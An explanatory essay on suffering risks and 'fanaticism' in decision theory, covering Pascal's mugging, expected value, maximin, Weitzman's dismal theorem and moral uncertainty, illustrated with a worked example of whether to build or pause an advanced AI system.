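# Unlimited suffering, fanaticism and worst-case reasoning about AI

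## Outcomes worse than extinction and the meaning of fanaticism

Most discussion of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence is about human extinction. A smaller body of work is about futures considered worse than extinction, in which enormous numbers of beings, perhaps digital ones, suffer severely for a very long time. Some of these arguments need only a small probability, because if suffering has no upper limit, a tiny chance of enough of it can outweigh everything else in a decision. Philosophers call a way of ranking options "fanatical" when it allows this. Whether such rankings are reasonable is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

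### Suffering risks

Daniel took an example from the television series *Black Mirror* in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, a talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time). In the story, people can upload human minds into small computing devices and sell them as virtual assistants. One upload, Greta, refuses to serve. Matt, whose job includes making the uploads comply, speeds up time for her so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel then asked his audience to imagine that the confinement lasts for the rest of Greta's life, and that a large population of uploads across the universe suffers the same confinement.

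He meant Greta to stand for a broad range of cases, not as a prediction, since any single scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as imagined. The digital cases assume that software could be sentient, meaning that it could have experiences and suffer. According to Daniel, few current views in the philosophy of mind rule this out in principle, though nobody has settled the matter. Superintelligent AI is relevant because it could make suffering possible on this scale, for instance by settling space or by running simulated minds for some unrelated goal.

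Daniel argues that a universe full of Gretas would be worse than extinction. He compares disasters on two measures from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk: scope, or how many individuals a disaster affects, and severity, or how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Extinction affects everyone alive and all future generations, and removes everything that would have been valuable to them, but a universe full of Gretas would also put something bad in its place. Daniel compares this to the lives of chickens in battery cages, which he takes to be so bad that it would be better not to bring the chickens into existence.

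So the ranking depends on the judgement that a life can be worse than no life. If a future contains both good and terrible lives, the ranking also depends on how much happiness can make up for torment, if any amount can. Someone who thinks that enough happiness can make up for any suffering may prefer such a future to extinction, while someone who gives severe suffering special priority may not.

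These possible futures are usually called suffering risks, or s-risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes Tobias Baumann, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering and defines s-risks as scenarios with "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The worst case Knutsson describes is a world of nothing but torment, cruelty and slaughter, whose innocent victims beg for death. Somewhat less horrible worlds also qualify, and so do futures with any number of good lives, as long as the severe suffering in them is vast. The definition does not require unlimited suffering, since a future with a million times all of Earth's past suffering would be an s-risk and its total would still be finite.

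Daniel rejects the argument that because s-risks are more or less by definition the worst risks, preventing them must be the best thing anyone can do. That also depends on how likely such an outcome is, whether anyone can do much about it, and how many people are already trying. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, rests the case for prioritizing them on three premises: that the long-term future should come before the present, that avoiding severe suffering should come before other goals, and that concentrating on particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected suffering. Expected suffering weights the amount of suffering in each outcome by its probability, so the size of the worst outcomes can largely determine the total.

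### Very large, unbounded and infinite

The total suffering in such a future could grow if there were more minds, each one suffered longer or more intensely, or minds were copied.

Knutsson considers the number of minds more basic than duration. If the number of beings were fixed, their lives might be horrible and very long, but there would be far less misery than if someone could keep creating more. For a digital mind, experienced time can differ from clock time. If six months passed for Greta in five of Matt's seconds, she was running about three million times faster than he was, and at that speed she would experience some three million years of confinement in one calendar year.

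Copying is an easy way to increase the number of sufferers. A digital mind is a program that anyone with a second machine can run twice, so the number of sufferers grows with the supply of hardware rather than with births or new design work. Whether two exact copies in exactly the same state hold twice the suffering of one is debatable. If they don't, copying matters only once the copies' experiences diverge.

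Intensity is the least clear of the four. A human nervous system presumably has a worst pain it can produce. A designed mind might not have the same limit, but it is hard to say what it would mean for intensity to increase forever, or even for one pain to be exactly twice as intense as another.

This uncertainty about intensity matters less for the total, which could be unlimited even if intensity is not. On a simple tally, total suffering is the number of minds times the years each one suffers times the intensity, so it has no limit if any one factor has none. This assumes that each extra year or mind counts for as much as the one before. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find this natural for years of bad life, which do not seem to them to become less bad as they add up.

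Disvalue (how bad an outcome is) is *unbounded*, or without a limit, if for any finite amount of badness a worse finite amount is possible. This is easy to confuse with disvalue that is very large or infinite. A very large total is still a definite number, and larger ones exist. For example, *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) quotes an estimate from Bostrom's work on space settlement that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space that includes our galaxy, could hold 10²³ biological humans. An *infinite* disvalue would be worse than all finite ones, but unboundedness doesn't imply that any such outcome exists. Similarly, there is no largest whole number, yet every whole number is finite. Torment "for an indefinite time" usually means torment with no fixed end date, and if it ever ends, its total is finite.

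On present knowledge, physics probably limits the total amount of suffering. Minds need matter and energy to run on, the known universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, and any civilisation could reach only part of it. But complete certainty about this limit is unjustified. Someone who gives even a minute probability to physics being wrong in the relevant way, or to our universe being a simulation inside a larger one, still has to consider outcomes beyond the limit. The limit also concerns only resources, so it doesn't determine how a decision-maker should weigh outcomes well below it.

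### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. Suppose that a person must choose between ten years of suffering for certain and a 1 in 100 chance of 5,000 years, and that every year is equally bad. The gamble's expected loss is

0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 50 years.

Suppose someone must choose between ten certain years of suffering and a 1% chance of 5,000 years. The gamble carries an expected fifty years of suffering, so an expected-value maximiser takes the certain ten, even though the gamble would lead to no suffering 99 times out of 100.

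If the chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the gamble's expected loss falls to 0.005 years, and it becomes the better choice. If the 5,000 years then rise to 50 million, the expected loss is back at 50. If disvalue is unbounded, a worse outcome can always offset a smaller probability in this way. If physics did set a firm cap, this would eventually stop being possible. With a known cap of 10⁵⁰ years, no chance smaller than one in 10⁴⁹ could outweigh the certain ten years. That restriction is too weak to exclude any probability that people normally assign to anything.

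### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument of this kind relies on an infinite gain. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that a person who cannot settle whether God exists should bet that he does. A believer gains an eternity of happiness if God exists and loses only the finite pleasures of a life without religion if he does not. Any positive probability times an infinite gain is infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely God's existence is.

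A standard reply is that there are many possible gods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. If every option carries some chance of an infinite reward, one can easily argue that the infinities cancel and the calculation can't be used to choose between them.

The finite version of the problem is harder to resolve. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The arrows (^) are a notation for very fast growth. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. A fourth arrow repeats this process, with the value of each tower setting the height of the next.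 The result is finite but far larger than any physical quantity.

The threat is almost certainly a lie, and Yudkowsky allows for that. He uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which hypotheses that take longer computer programs to express are less probable. Magic powers from outside the universe take a long program to express, so their probability is extremely low. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so raising the threat to that number barely lengthens the program or lowers the probability, while vastly increasing the stakes. Yudkowsky illustrates the low probability with a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3^^^^3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

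He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than conclude that one should pay, and he left the problem open. He worried about an AI built to calculate in this way. A person instinctively dismisses the stranger, but a program that strictly maximised expected value would not, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did.

Yudkowsky's stranger threatens to kill simulated people rather than torment them. The version with a bad outcome therefore came first. Two years later, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) rewrote the puzzle as a dialogue with a promised reward and credited Yudkowsky with the name.

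In Bostrom's version, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow. Pascal declines because he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal sensibly answers that he is far less likely to receive so much money than a little. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers happy days of life. Pascal values each extra day as much as the last, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the probability that the mugger both has the powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which is worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal says that he sees no flaw in the mathematics but raises his doubts about infinite values. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and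 Pascal hands over the wallet.

Given Pascal's values and the 1 in 10 quadrillion probability he grants the mugger, paying has the higher expected value. Whether he should have granted even that probability is a separate dispute.

### Fanaticism

Small chances of serious harm often justify sacrifices. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) begins with the example of Kayla, who has a slight cough that is almost certainly an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Few people would call that unreasonable. Russell asks how far such trade-offs can go, and states two principles on which they have no limit.

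Positive fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good *x* and any non-zero probability *p*, some finite good *y* is so great that it would be "better to have *y* with probability *p* than to have *x* for sure". Negative fanaticism, the counterpart that matters for suffering risks, is the view that, for any finite loss *x* and any non-zero probability *p*, some finite loss *y* is so bad that it would be "better to have *x* for sure than to have *y* with probability *p*".

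In negative fanaticism, the sure loss and the probability are set first, and *y* is then chosen to be bad enough. This does not imply that a tiny chance of any dreadful outcome should outweigh a sure loss. If the sure loss is 1,000 years of suffering and the probability is one in a trillion, an expected-value maximiser who counts every year equally will accept the 1,000 years to avoid that chance only if the other outcome exceeds 10¹⁵ years. Someone who rejects negative fanaticism may hold that for some sure loss and some probability, no finite outcome would be bad enough, however many minds and years it contained.

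Russell thinks it is natural, but not logically necessary, to accept both the positive and negative theses or reject both. Someone could think that there is a limit to how good happiness can be but no limit to how bad suffering can be, which would give them a reason to accept only the negative thesis.

Beckstead and Thomas use the word "recklessness" for nearly the same property as positive fanaticism. They also describe a negative form, in which a person prefers many years of suffering for sure to an arbitrarily small probability of sufficiently many more such years. They avoid the word "fanaticism" because other writers have used it for several different things, including an obsession with infinite payoffs. They show that a person who ranks simple gambles by expected value is reckless exactly when the value of finite outcomes is unbounded, which in the negative case means that it has no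 lower limit. Giving up expected value doesn't necessarily avoid fanaticism, because, as Russell points out, some other ways of weighing risks lead to it too.

The term "fanaticism" came from Bostrom, who used it in another context in 2011, and Russell remarks that it seems to have caught on. In ordinary speech, a fanatic is a zealot who cannot be argued with and may be dangerous. Here the term describes a structural property of a ranking of options and is not an insult, so a mild and open-minded person can hold a fanatical theory of value. Russell finds neither of the two arguments he examines persuasive, and says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

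People who worry about vast future suffering have four main ways to respond. Some accept negative fanaticism and let a tiny chance of extreme suffering determine their choices. Others set a lower limit on utility, so that past some point more suffering hardly affects the choice. Others set no limit on how bad an outcome can be, but argue that the probability of an extreme claim should fall about as fast as its stakes rise, or faster. And some deny that the chance of vast suffering is tiny, in which case one can take it seriously without being a fanatic.

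## How unlimited badness takes over expected-value and worst-case rules

Suppose a government must choose between letting companies build an advanced AI system now and making them pause. Extinction has a value of −1 and mass torment has a value of −D, so if D is 1,000, the torment is as bad as 1,000 extinctions. Building brings a 10% chance of extinction, a one-in-a-million chance of mass torment, and otherwise a good future worth +0.5. Pausing brings a 4% chance of extinction, a one-in-ten-million chance of the same torment, and otherwise a future worth only +0.1, because people miss out on most of the system's benefits. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

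### Building or pausing

The expected values are

building: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.899999 × 0.5 − 0.000001 × D ≈ 0.35 − 0.000001 D

pausing: 0.04 × (−1) + 0.9599999 × 0.1 − 0.0000001 × D ≈ 0.056 − 0.0000001 D

Without the torment, building beats pausing by about 0.294, because it loses 0.06 through the extra risk of extinction and gains 0.354 from the better future. With the torment, building also loses 0.0000009 × D relative to pausing. The two options are equal when that loss is 0.294, so D is 0.294 / 0.0000009, or about 327,000 extinctions.

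| Disvalue of the torment (D, in extinctions) | Expected value of building | Expected value of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.349 | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 0.250 | 0.046 |
| 327,000 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.650 | −0.044 |
| 1,000,000,000 | −999.65 | −99.94 |

Building has the higher expected value when D is below the break-even figure, and pausing does when D is above it. Below that figure, the torment hardly affects the comparison unless D is close to it. In the bottom row, extinction and the good future have almost no effect on the result, although together they make up at least 99.9999% of the probability under either option.

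Copying could quickly bring D to the break-even figure of 327,000. If the torment starts out as bad as one extinction and someone keeps doubling the number of tormented minds, D passes that figure at the nineteenth doubling, provided that each copy counts in full.

Swapping the two torment probabilities gives building the one-in-ten-million chance and pausing the one-in-a-million chance. Building then leads by 0.294 *plus* 0.0000009 × D, so it wins at every D, and its lead grows as the torment gets worse.

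So the size of D determines whether the tail (the most extreme and least likely outcomes) controls the decision, and the gap between the two torment probabilities determines which option the tail favours. If disvalue is unbounded, the tail can still control the decision when both probabilities are a thousand times smaller. The break-even figure rises a thousandfold, to 327 million, but some outcomes are worse than that. If the two probabilities are equal, the torment cancels out and D has no effect.

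With D at a billion, a difference of three in ten billion between the two torment probabilities is enough to overturn building's lead. Nobody can estimate the chance of mass digital torment that accurately, and it isn't obvious which option makes torment more likely. A hurried project might carelessly create suffering minds, but a pause might let a less careful developer build first. An argument for a pause based on unlimited suffering therefore has to claim that pausing makes torment slightly less likely, as well as make a claim about how bad torment could be.

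The example also leaves out extremely good outcomes. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) includes a dialogue in which such an outcome outweighs near-certain torment. Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. If the coin lands on tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. This can continue for up to a billion years. The chance that the coin will ever land on heads is one in Graham's number, a finite number far too large to write out in ordinary notation. If it does, Satan will create a million times Graham's number of happy planets. The expected number of happy planets is a million, so Pascal accepts, and the torture begins.

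If building had a one-in-a-million chance of a future as good as the torment is bad, the two would cancel out and building would come out ahead. Only someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could still object on account of the torment. Kosonen also points out that this kind of problem can arise when utility is bounded, if the limit is very large. Here, the torment could determine the choice if the limit is anything worse than 327,000 extinctions.

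Some people defend maximizing expected value as the policy that works out best over many repetitions. Kosonen replies that this depends on which gambles come up, since someone who keeps accepting Satan's offer almost certainly gets only torture. The same problem arises in choosing whether to build or pause when D is a million. If 1,000 planets each made the choice once and all built, there is about a 99.9% chance that none would suffer the torment, in which case they would do much better on average than if they had all paused. Pausing would reliably do better only over many millions of planets. An argument for letting the possible torment settle a single choice has to rest on something other than long-run averages.

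### When the sum has no end

So far, the torment has had a single size, but someone who worries about it will give some probability to many sizes. The total expected badness then depends on how fast the probability falls as the size grows.

Suppose building the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing torment of size 1,000, which adds 0.001 to the expected disvalue of building it. Then consider torments of size 10,000, 100,000 and so on.

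| Each tenfold worse outcome is | Successive sizes add | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times rarer | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025, … | 0.002 |
| 10 times rarer | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, … | grows without end, reaching 0.294 at the 294th size |
| 5 times rarer | 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, … | grows without end, passing 0.294 at the ninth size |

If each tenfold increase in badness makes an outcome at most ten times rarer, expected disvalue grows without limit. If the rarity factor stays above ten by some fixed margin, the total is finite. If the factor is above ten but approaches it, the total may be finite or infinite. The St Petersburg gamble is the best-known game in which outcomes become rarer in exact proportion to their size, since each doubled prize is half as likely.

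In the bottom row, the ninth size is a torment as bad as 100 billion extinctions, with a probability of about 2.6 in a trillion. No one's experience could show whether the right factor at that size is five or twenty, yet one factor would make the torment negligible and the other would make it determine the choice.

A physical limit on suffering would make every total finite, but would not make the totals reliable. If no torment could be worse than 10⁵⁰ extinctions, the middle row would add up to 0.048, too little to change the decision. The bottom row would add up to about 280 billion, nearly all of it from the last few sizes before the limit. Raising the limit tenfold would roughly double that total.

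If the expected disvalue of both options grows without limit, both have an expected value of minus infinity, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Sometimes the options can still be compared by ignoring all torment beyond some size, then raising that cut-off. If pausing is a tenth as likely as building to cause torment of each size, pausing eventually comes out better and stays better as the cut-off rises. But suppose building is more likely to cause torment of the first, third and fifth sizes, pausing is more likely to cause torment of the second, fourth and sixth, and so on, with the difference in expected disvalue doubling at each size. Then the better option changes each time the cut-off rises by one size, so the comparison has no final answer.

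### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued about the same problem in climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to protect people living about two centuries from now, when nobody can rule out a disaster.

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, measured welfare by consumption after subtracting climate damage, with today's level set to 1. He took 2 as a plausible value for the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike gambling with their living standards. With this value, the utility of consumption C is −1/C plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, utility is −10 at a tenth of today's consumption and −100 at a hundredth, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. One extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C², so it is worth 10,000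 times as much to people living on a hundredth of today's level as it is to us. The amount people should give up now for one guaranteed extra unit in the future depends on the average of 1/C² over all possible futures.

If economists knew exactly how widely growth could vary, and the possibilities followed a bell curve, the average would be finite, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster than the worth of an extra unit rises. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and averaging over all the spreads that could fit the data produces Student's t distribution, which has a much fatter tail.

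The effect appears only for extremely large collapses in consumption. Suppose the combined strength of data and prior knowledge in Weitzman's formula is 50. Doubling the logarithm of the collapse, from 22,000-fold to 485-million-fold, makes the outcome very roughly 10¹⁵ times rarer but raises the worth of an extra unit of consumption only 485 million times, so the larger collapse counts for less. If the logarithm doubles again, the probability falls by about the same factor, but the worth of an extra unit rises by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. From there on, larger collapses count for more and more. With more data, this reversal happens at a larger collapse, but it still happens.

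Nobody can live on a 485-millionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman set a lower limit at something like starvation. He based the limit on a number, λ, which measures how much consumption a society would give up for a small reduction in its risk of destruction. Under his dismal theorem, however much data there is, the amount people should give up for a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows. The lower limit on consumption removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on λ, which nobody knows. In Weitzman's example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it if λ is 1,000. If λ is 100, which is roughly what studies imply for a single human life, the same formulas give about 33%.

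Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for potentially unlimited losses. He objected to the usual practice of ignoring outcomes below some probability, because the cutoff was arbitrary and could change the answer. For climate change, he estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 °C and a 1% chance of warming above 20 °C, figures he called "unbelievably crude". He didn't claim to know how much caution the theorem justified. He also left open how to compare the bad tail of climate change with the bad tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Pausing AI raises the same question if a pause has a bad tail too.

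William Nordhaus, a climate economist at Yale, accepted the mathematics but thought that its conditions were rarely met. Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simpler model in which the probability density of very low consumption C is proportional to Cᵏ, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. If α is the coefficient of risk aversion, expected utility is finite only when k + 2 is greater than α. It is finite with k at 1.5 and α at 2.5, but minus infinity with k at 1 and α at 3.5. A fat tail therefore doesn't make expected utility minus infinity by itself. As in the table of torment sizes, the result depends on whether the probabilities shrink fast enough to offset the growing badness, which here depends on aversion to very low consumption.

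He then looked for evidence about the tail. Ice-core records of carbon dioxide and temperature suggested to him that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12 °C of warming. He also measured economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that their tail was too thin to produce the theorem's result unless people were far more averse to risk than they usually appear to be. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature wouldn't be enough to rule out that result, since nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. The later paper *Testing the dismal theorem* reports a statistical test on estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Estimates from two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, but those from the third did when the discount rate, which reduces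 the weight of future harms, was low.

Nordhaus also objected to the utility function itself. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would wipe everyone out, even if the probability of impact is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He preferred to treat zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

That reply works better for climate change than for torment. Consumption can't fall below zero, so one can put a finite number on how bad it would be for everyone to die. Suffering has no similar limit, because someone can always add more minds or more years. Nordhaus could also estimate a tail from past economic collapses, but there is no record of past digital torment to use in the same way.

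But another of Nordhaus's points does carry over: an infinite expected loss need not affect the choice between policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to the decision, however much they add to the expected loss. He suggests a practical test, using building codes for earthquakes as an example. Planners could first work out how far from a fault line to allow building if they ignore any earthquake rarer than once in 100 years. They could then include rarer and rarer earthquakes and see whether the recommended distance settles down or keeps growing. For AI, this means adding ever-worse torments to both options and checking whether the choice ever stops changing. In the single-size example, it changes only once, at 327,000.

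### Maximin and the missing worst case

Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities might ignore probabilities altogether and use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, maximin ranks building and pausing equally because both have the same worst outcome, a torment of size D. It doesn't matter under this rule that pausing makes that outcome ten times less likely. A common way to break ties is to compare the next-worst outcomes. Here that is extinction for both options, so the tie remains, and the comparison moves to the good futures, where building's +0.5 beats pausing's +0.1. With this tie-breaker, maximin chooses building at every D, even though it sounds like a cautious rule.

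If pausing ruled out torment completely, maximin would recommend it for any D above 1, even if it made extinction 99% likely. Reducing the chance of torment from one in ten million to zero would then matter more than any change in the risk of extinction.

Maximin trivially satisfies the definition of negative fanaticism because it ignores the probability of the worst outcome altogether, rather than multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. An expected-value maximiser accepts 1,000 certain years of suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a longer period only if that period exceeds 10¹⁵ years. Maximin requires accepting the same 1,000 years to avoid even a one-in-a-googol chance of 1,001 years.

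If disvalue is unbounded, maximin may give no verdict. Suppose that every finite level of torment remains possible whichever option the government chooses. Then neither option has a worst outcome, just as there is no lowest negative number. If we call the worst case of each minus infinity, all such options tie. Both options can still have finite expected values if, for example, each tenfold worse torment is twenty times rarer. Falling probabilities don't help maximin, because it ignores how likely each outcome is.

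### Limiting maximin to realistic cases

John Rawls, the political philosopher who made maximin famous, recommended it only under three conditions. People must have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees them, and the options it rejects must have possible outcomes they could hardly accept. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a narrow version of the precautionary principle. He added that the outcomes considered should be realistic, so that people don't base policy on disasters that are merely imaginable.

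The realism condition would rule out the threat from Yudkowsky's stranger, who says he will kill an astronomical number of simulated people. Its effect on the choice between building and pausing is less clear. If torment is unrealistic under both options, the worst realistic outcome of each is extinction, and maximin ties. It also ties if torment is realistic under both. Pausing wins only if a one-in-a-million chance of torment counts as realistic and a one-in-ten-million chance does not, so the result depends on the probability threshold someone chooses.

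That is awkward, because Rawls's conditions apply only when people can't trust the probabilities, and someone who can say that a disaster is too unlikely to be realistic seems to know something about its probability. A defender of Gardiner could answer that this takes only a rough judgement. Without putting a number on either, people can recognise that an asteroid strike has a known cause and a plausible route to happening, and that a stranger's claimed magic powers don't. Digital torment falls between the two. We can describe how it might happen, through people copying software that can suffer, but nobody knows whether such software is possible.

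The condition about gains is also hard to meet. In the example, a good future is worth five times as much after building as after pausing, and the difference of 0.4 is nearly half the badness of extinction. People may well care about a gain that large.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

One could instead keep the probabilities but give the worst outcomes more weight than expected value does. Beckstead and Thomas consider the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility the best-defended theory of this kind. It gives each outcome an ordinary utility and uses a risk function, r, to transform probabilities. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r applied to the probability of doing at least that well.

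Take a gamble with probability p of a torment of size D and otherwise nothing. The worst outcome is −D. The improvement from −D to 0 is worth D and has probability 1 − p, so the gamble's value is

−D + r(1 − p) × D = −[1 − r(1 − p)] × D.

With r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(q) = q², which gives a one-in-a-million torment almost exactly twice its ordinary weight. In the build-or-pause example, this lowers the break-even point from about 327,000 extinctions to about 112,000. A risk-seeking person might use r(q) = √q, which gives the torment about half its ordinary weight and raises the break-even point to about 767,000.

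Neither function removes the break-even point. Buchak's formal theory requires r to keep rising all the way to 1, so the weight on the torment is above zero for any p above zero, and its product with a large enough D can outweigh anything. Risk-weighted expected utility therefore leads to negative fanaticism unless utility has a lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak sometimes considers letting r be flat in places. If r reached 1 before the probability did, the theory would ignore small enough chances of disaster.

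In ordinary expected utility theory, some attitudes to risk can avoid negative fanaticism. Aversion to risk means that each extra unit of a good thing adds less utility than the last, which can limit how much a good outcome is worth. Beckstead and Thomas observe that a similar limit on how bad an outcome can be requires extreme risk seeking, so that each extra year of suffering matters less than the one before. A person who is cautious about suffering finds each extra year worse than the last, so they move further from the limit and reach the break-even point sooner.

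### Uncertainty about which moral theory is true

A similar problem arises when people are unsure about ethics itself. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) study an agent that has some confidence, or *credence*, in each of several moral theories. The credences add up to 1, and each theory gives every possible action a number. One popular rule, which philosophers call *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, treats these credences as if they were probabilities of outcomes. It multiplies each theory's number for an action by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

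In one example, a firefighting robot can attend to only one of two rooms. The right room certainly contains one person. The left room has four registered residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average, and rates the left −1 and the right −2. The robot's version of deontology, the view that some duties hold regardless of the consequences, favours the person who is certainly in danger and rates the left −10,000 and the right −1,000. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology. Weighted by credence, the ratings total −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes to the room deontology favours.

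Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k-fanatical* if, for any starting set of theories and actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that take over the decision. The new theories take over if the rule then ranks the actions as it would under the new theories alone, and this ranking differs from the one it would give under the original theories alone. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

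They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. The proof constructs a theory whose ratings include a factor of one divided by its own credence, which cancels out the credence when the expectation is calculated. A theory with a credence of one in a trillion has its ratings multiplied by a trillion, and a further factor makes them large enough to outweigh those of the other theories. They also prove that maximin is Pascalian when applied to theories instead of outcomes. In this case, the new theory only has to rate every action lower than any existing theory does. Its ratings are then always the worst, so maximin follows its ranking.

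Both proofs assume that ratings have no upper or lower limit and that the theories share a common scale, so that one theory's −1,000 can be compared with another's −2. Without a common scale, the calculation can't be done and the result doesn't follow. The theorems apply to disagreement about how bad the torment would be, rather than directly to its probability. Suppose the government has 99% credence in a view on which the torment is as bad as 1,000 extinctions, and 1% in a view on which it is as bad as a billion. The credence-weighted D is about 10 million, some thirty times the break-even figure, so the rule recommends pausing even though the view with 99% credence recommends building.

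Beckstead and Thomas similarly conclude that if an agent handles its uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility, having any credence at all in a reckless theory of value makes the agent reckless. So someone who thinks that unbounded disvalue is probably a mistake can still end up choosing as though it were correct.

Szabo and colleagues propose two rules that avoid this to different degrees. One is a trimmed average, which ignores the theories that rate an action most extremely, up to a chosen share of credence at each end. With a 10% trim, the robot ignores deontology and goes to the left room. This rule is still fanatical for theories with more credence than the trim removes. The other rule is to choose the action with the highest credence-weighted median rating, which is not fanatical by their definition. However, a theory with 51% credence then determines every choice, no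 matter how much is at stake according to the other 49%. They suggest that a moderate trim is probably the better compromise.

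## The view that tiny chances of extreme suffering should decide

One response to these results is to accept that a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh a serious and certain harm. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, finds few philosophers who have defended this kind of reasoning. Those few, including Pascal and Derek Parfit, mostly defended it because expected value theory required it. Wilkinson thinks people should accept it even if expected value theory is false, because every way of avoiding it is worse. He and others who make this case write mostly about tiny chances of enormous goods, and some of their arguments need an extra premise to apply to suffering.

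### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years with probability 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for a number of years written as a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros. The ticket has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

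The same argument applies to torture. Suppose a regime will certainly torture 100 people. A 99.9% chance that it tortures 1,000 people, with a 0.1% chance that it tortures nobody, seems worse, since it almost certainly means ten times as many victims. A 99.8% chance of 10,000 victims seems worse again. After about 13,800 such steps, the chance of any torture has fallen to one in a million, and after 50,000 it is about two in 10²². If each prospect is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first, so it would be better to let the regime torture 100 people for certain than to run a tiny risk of torture that will almost certainly never happen.

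Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion has two options. They can accept *non-transitivity*, on which C can be worse than B and B worse than A without C being worse than A. Or they can accept *negative timidity*, on which the next prospect is not worse at some step, because no increase in the number of victims can outweigh a slight reduction in the probability of torture. If each step cuts the probability by 0.1% of its value, there is some number of victims and some probability at which they would accept any larger number of victims in return for that cut.

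Making the steps smaller doesn't help, because the chain still has to break at one of them. A threshold, such as one in a million, that the probability approaches but never crosses doesn't help either. Once the probability is close enough to the threshold, one slight reduction reaches it and another goes below it. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and they find all three hard to accept. They don't examine non-transitivity in detail, but they think the problems with the other two are a fair reason to take it more seriously.

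A defender of negative timidity might say that when the stakes are already terrible, even a slight change in probability matters a lot. Beckstead and Thomas have an argument against this reply, and their argument also works with torture. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine will torture 1,000 people. Someone then alters the machine so that, if it starts, it tortures 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This is surely worse. A second alteration raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such alterations, there is a 9.9% chance that the machine tortures 10¹⁰⁰³ people and a 0.1% chance that it starts but tortures nobody. If every alteration makes things worse, the final machine is worse than the original. Anyone who denies this has to say that, for at least one alteration, sparing one person in the unlikely case makes up for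 torturing ten times as many people in a case 99 times as likely.

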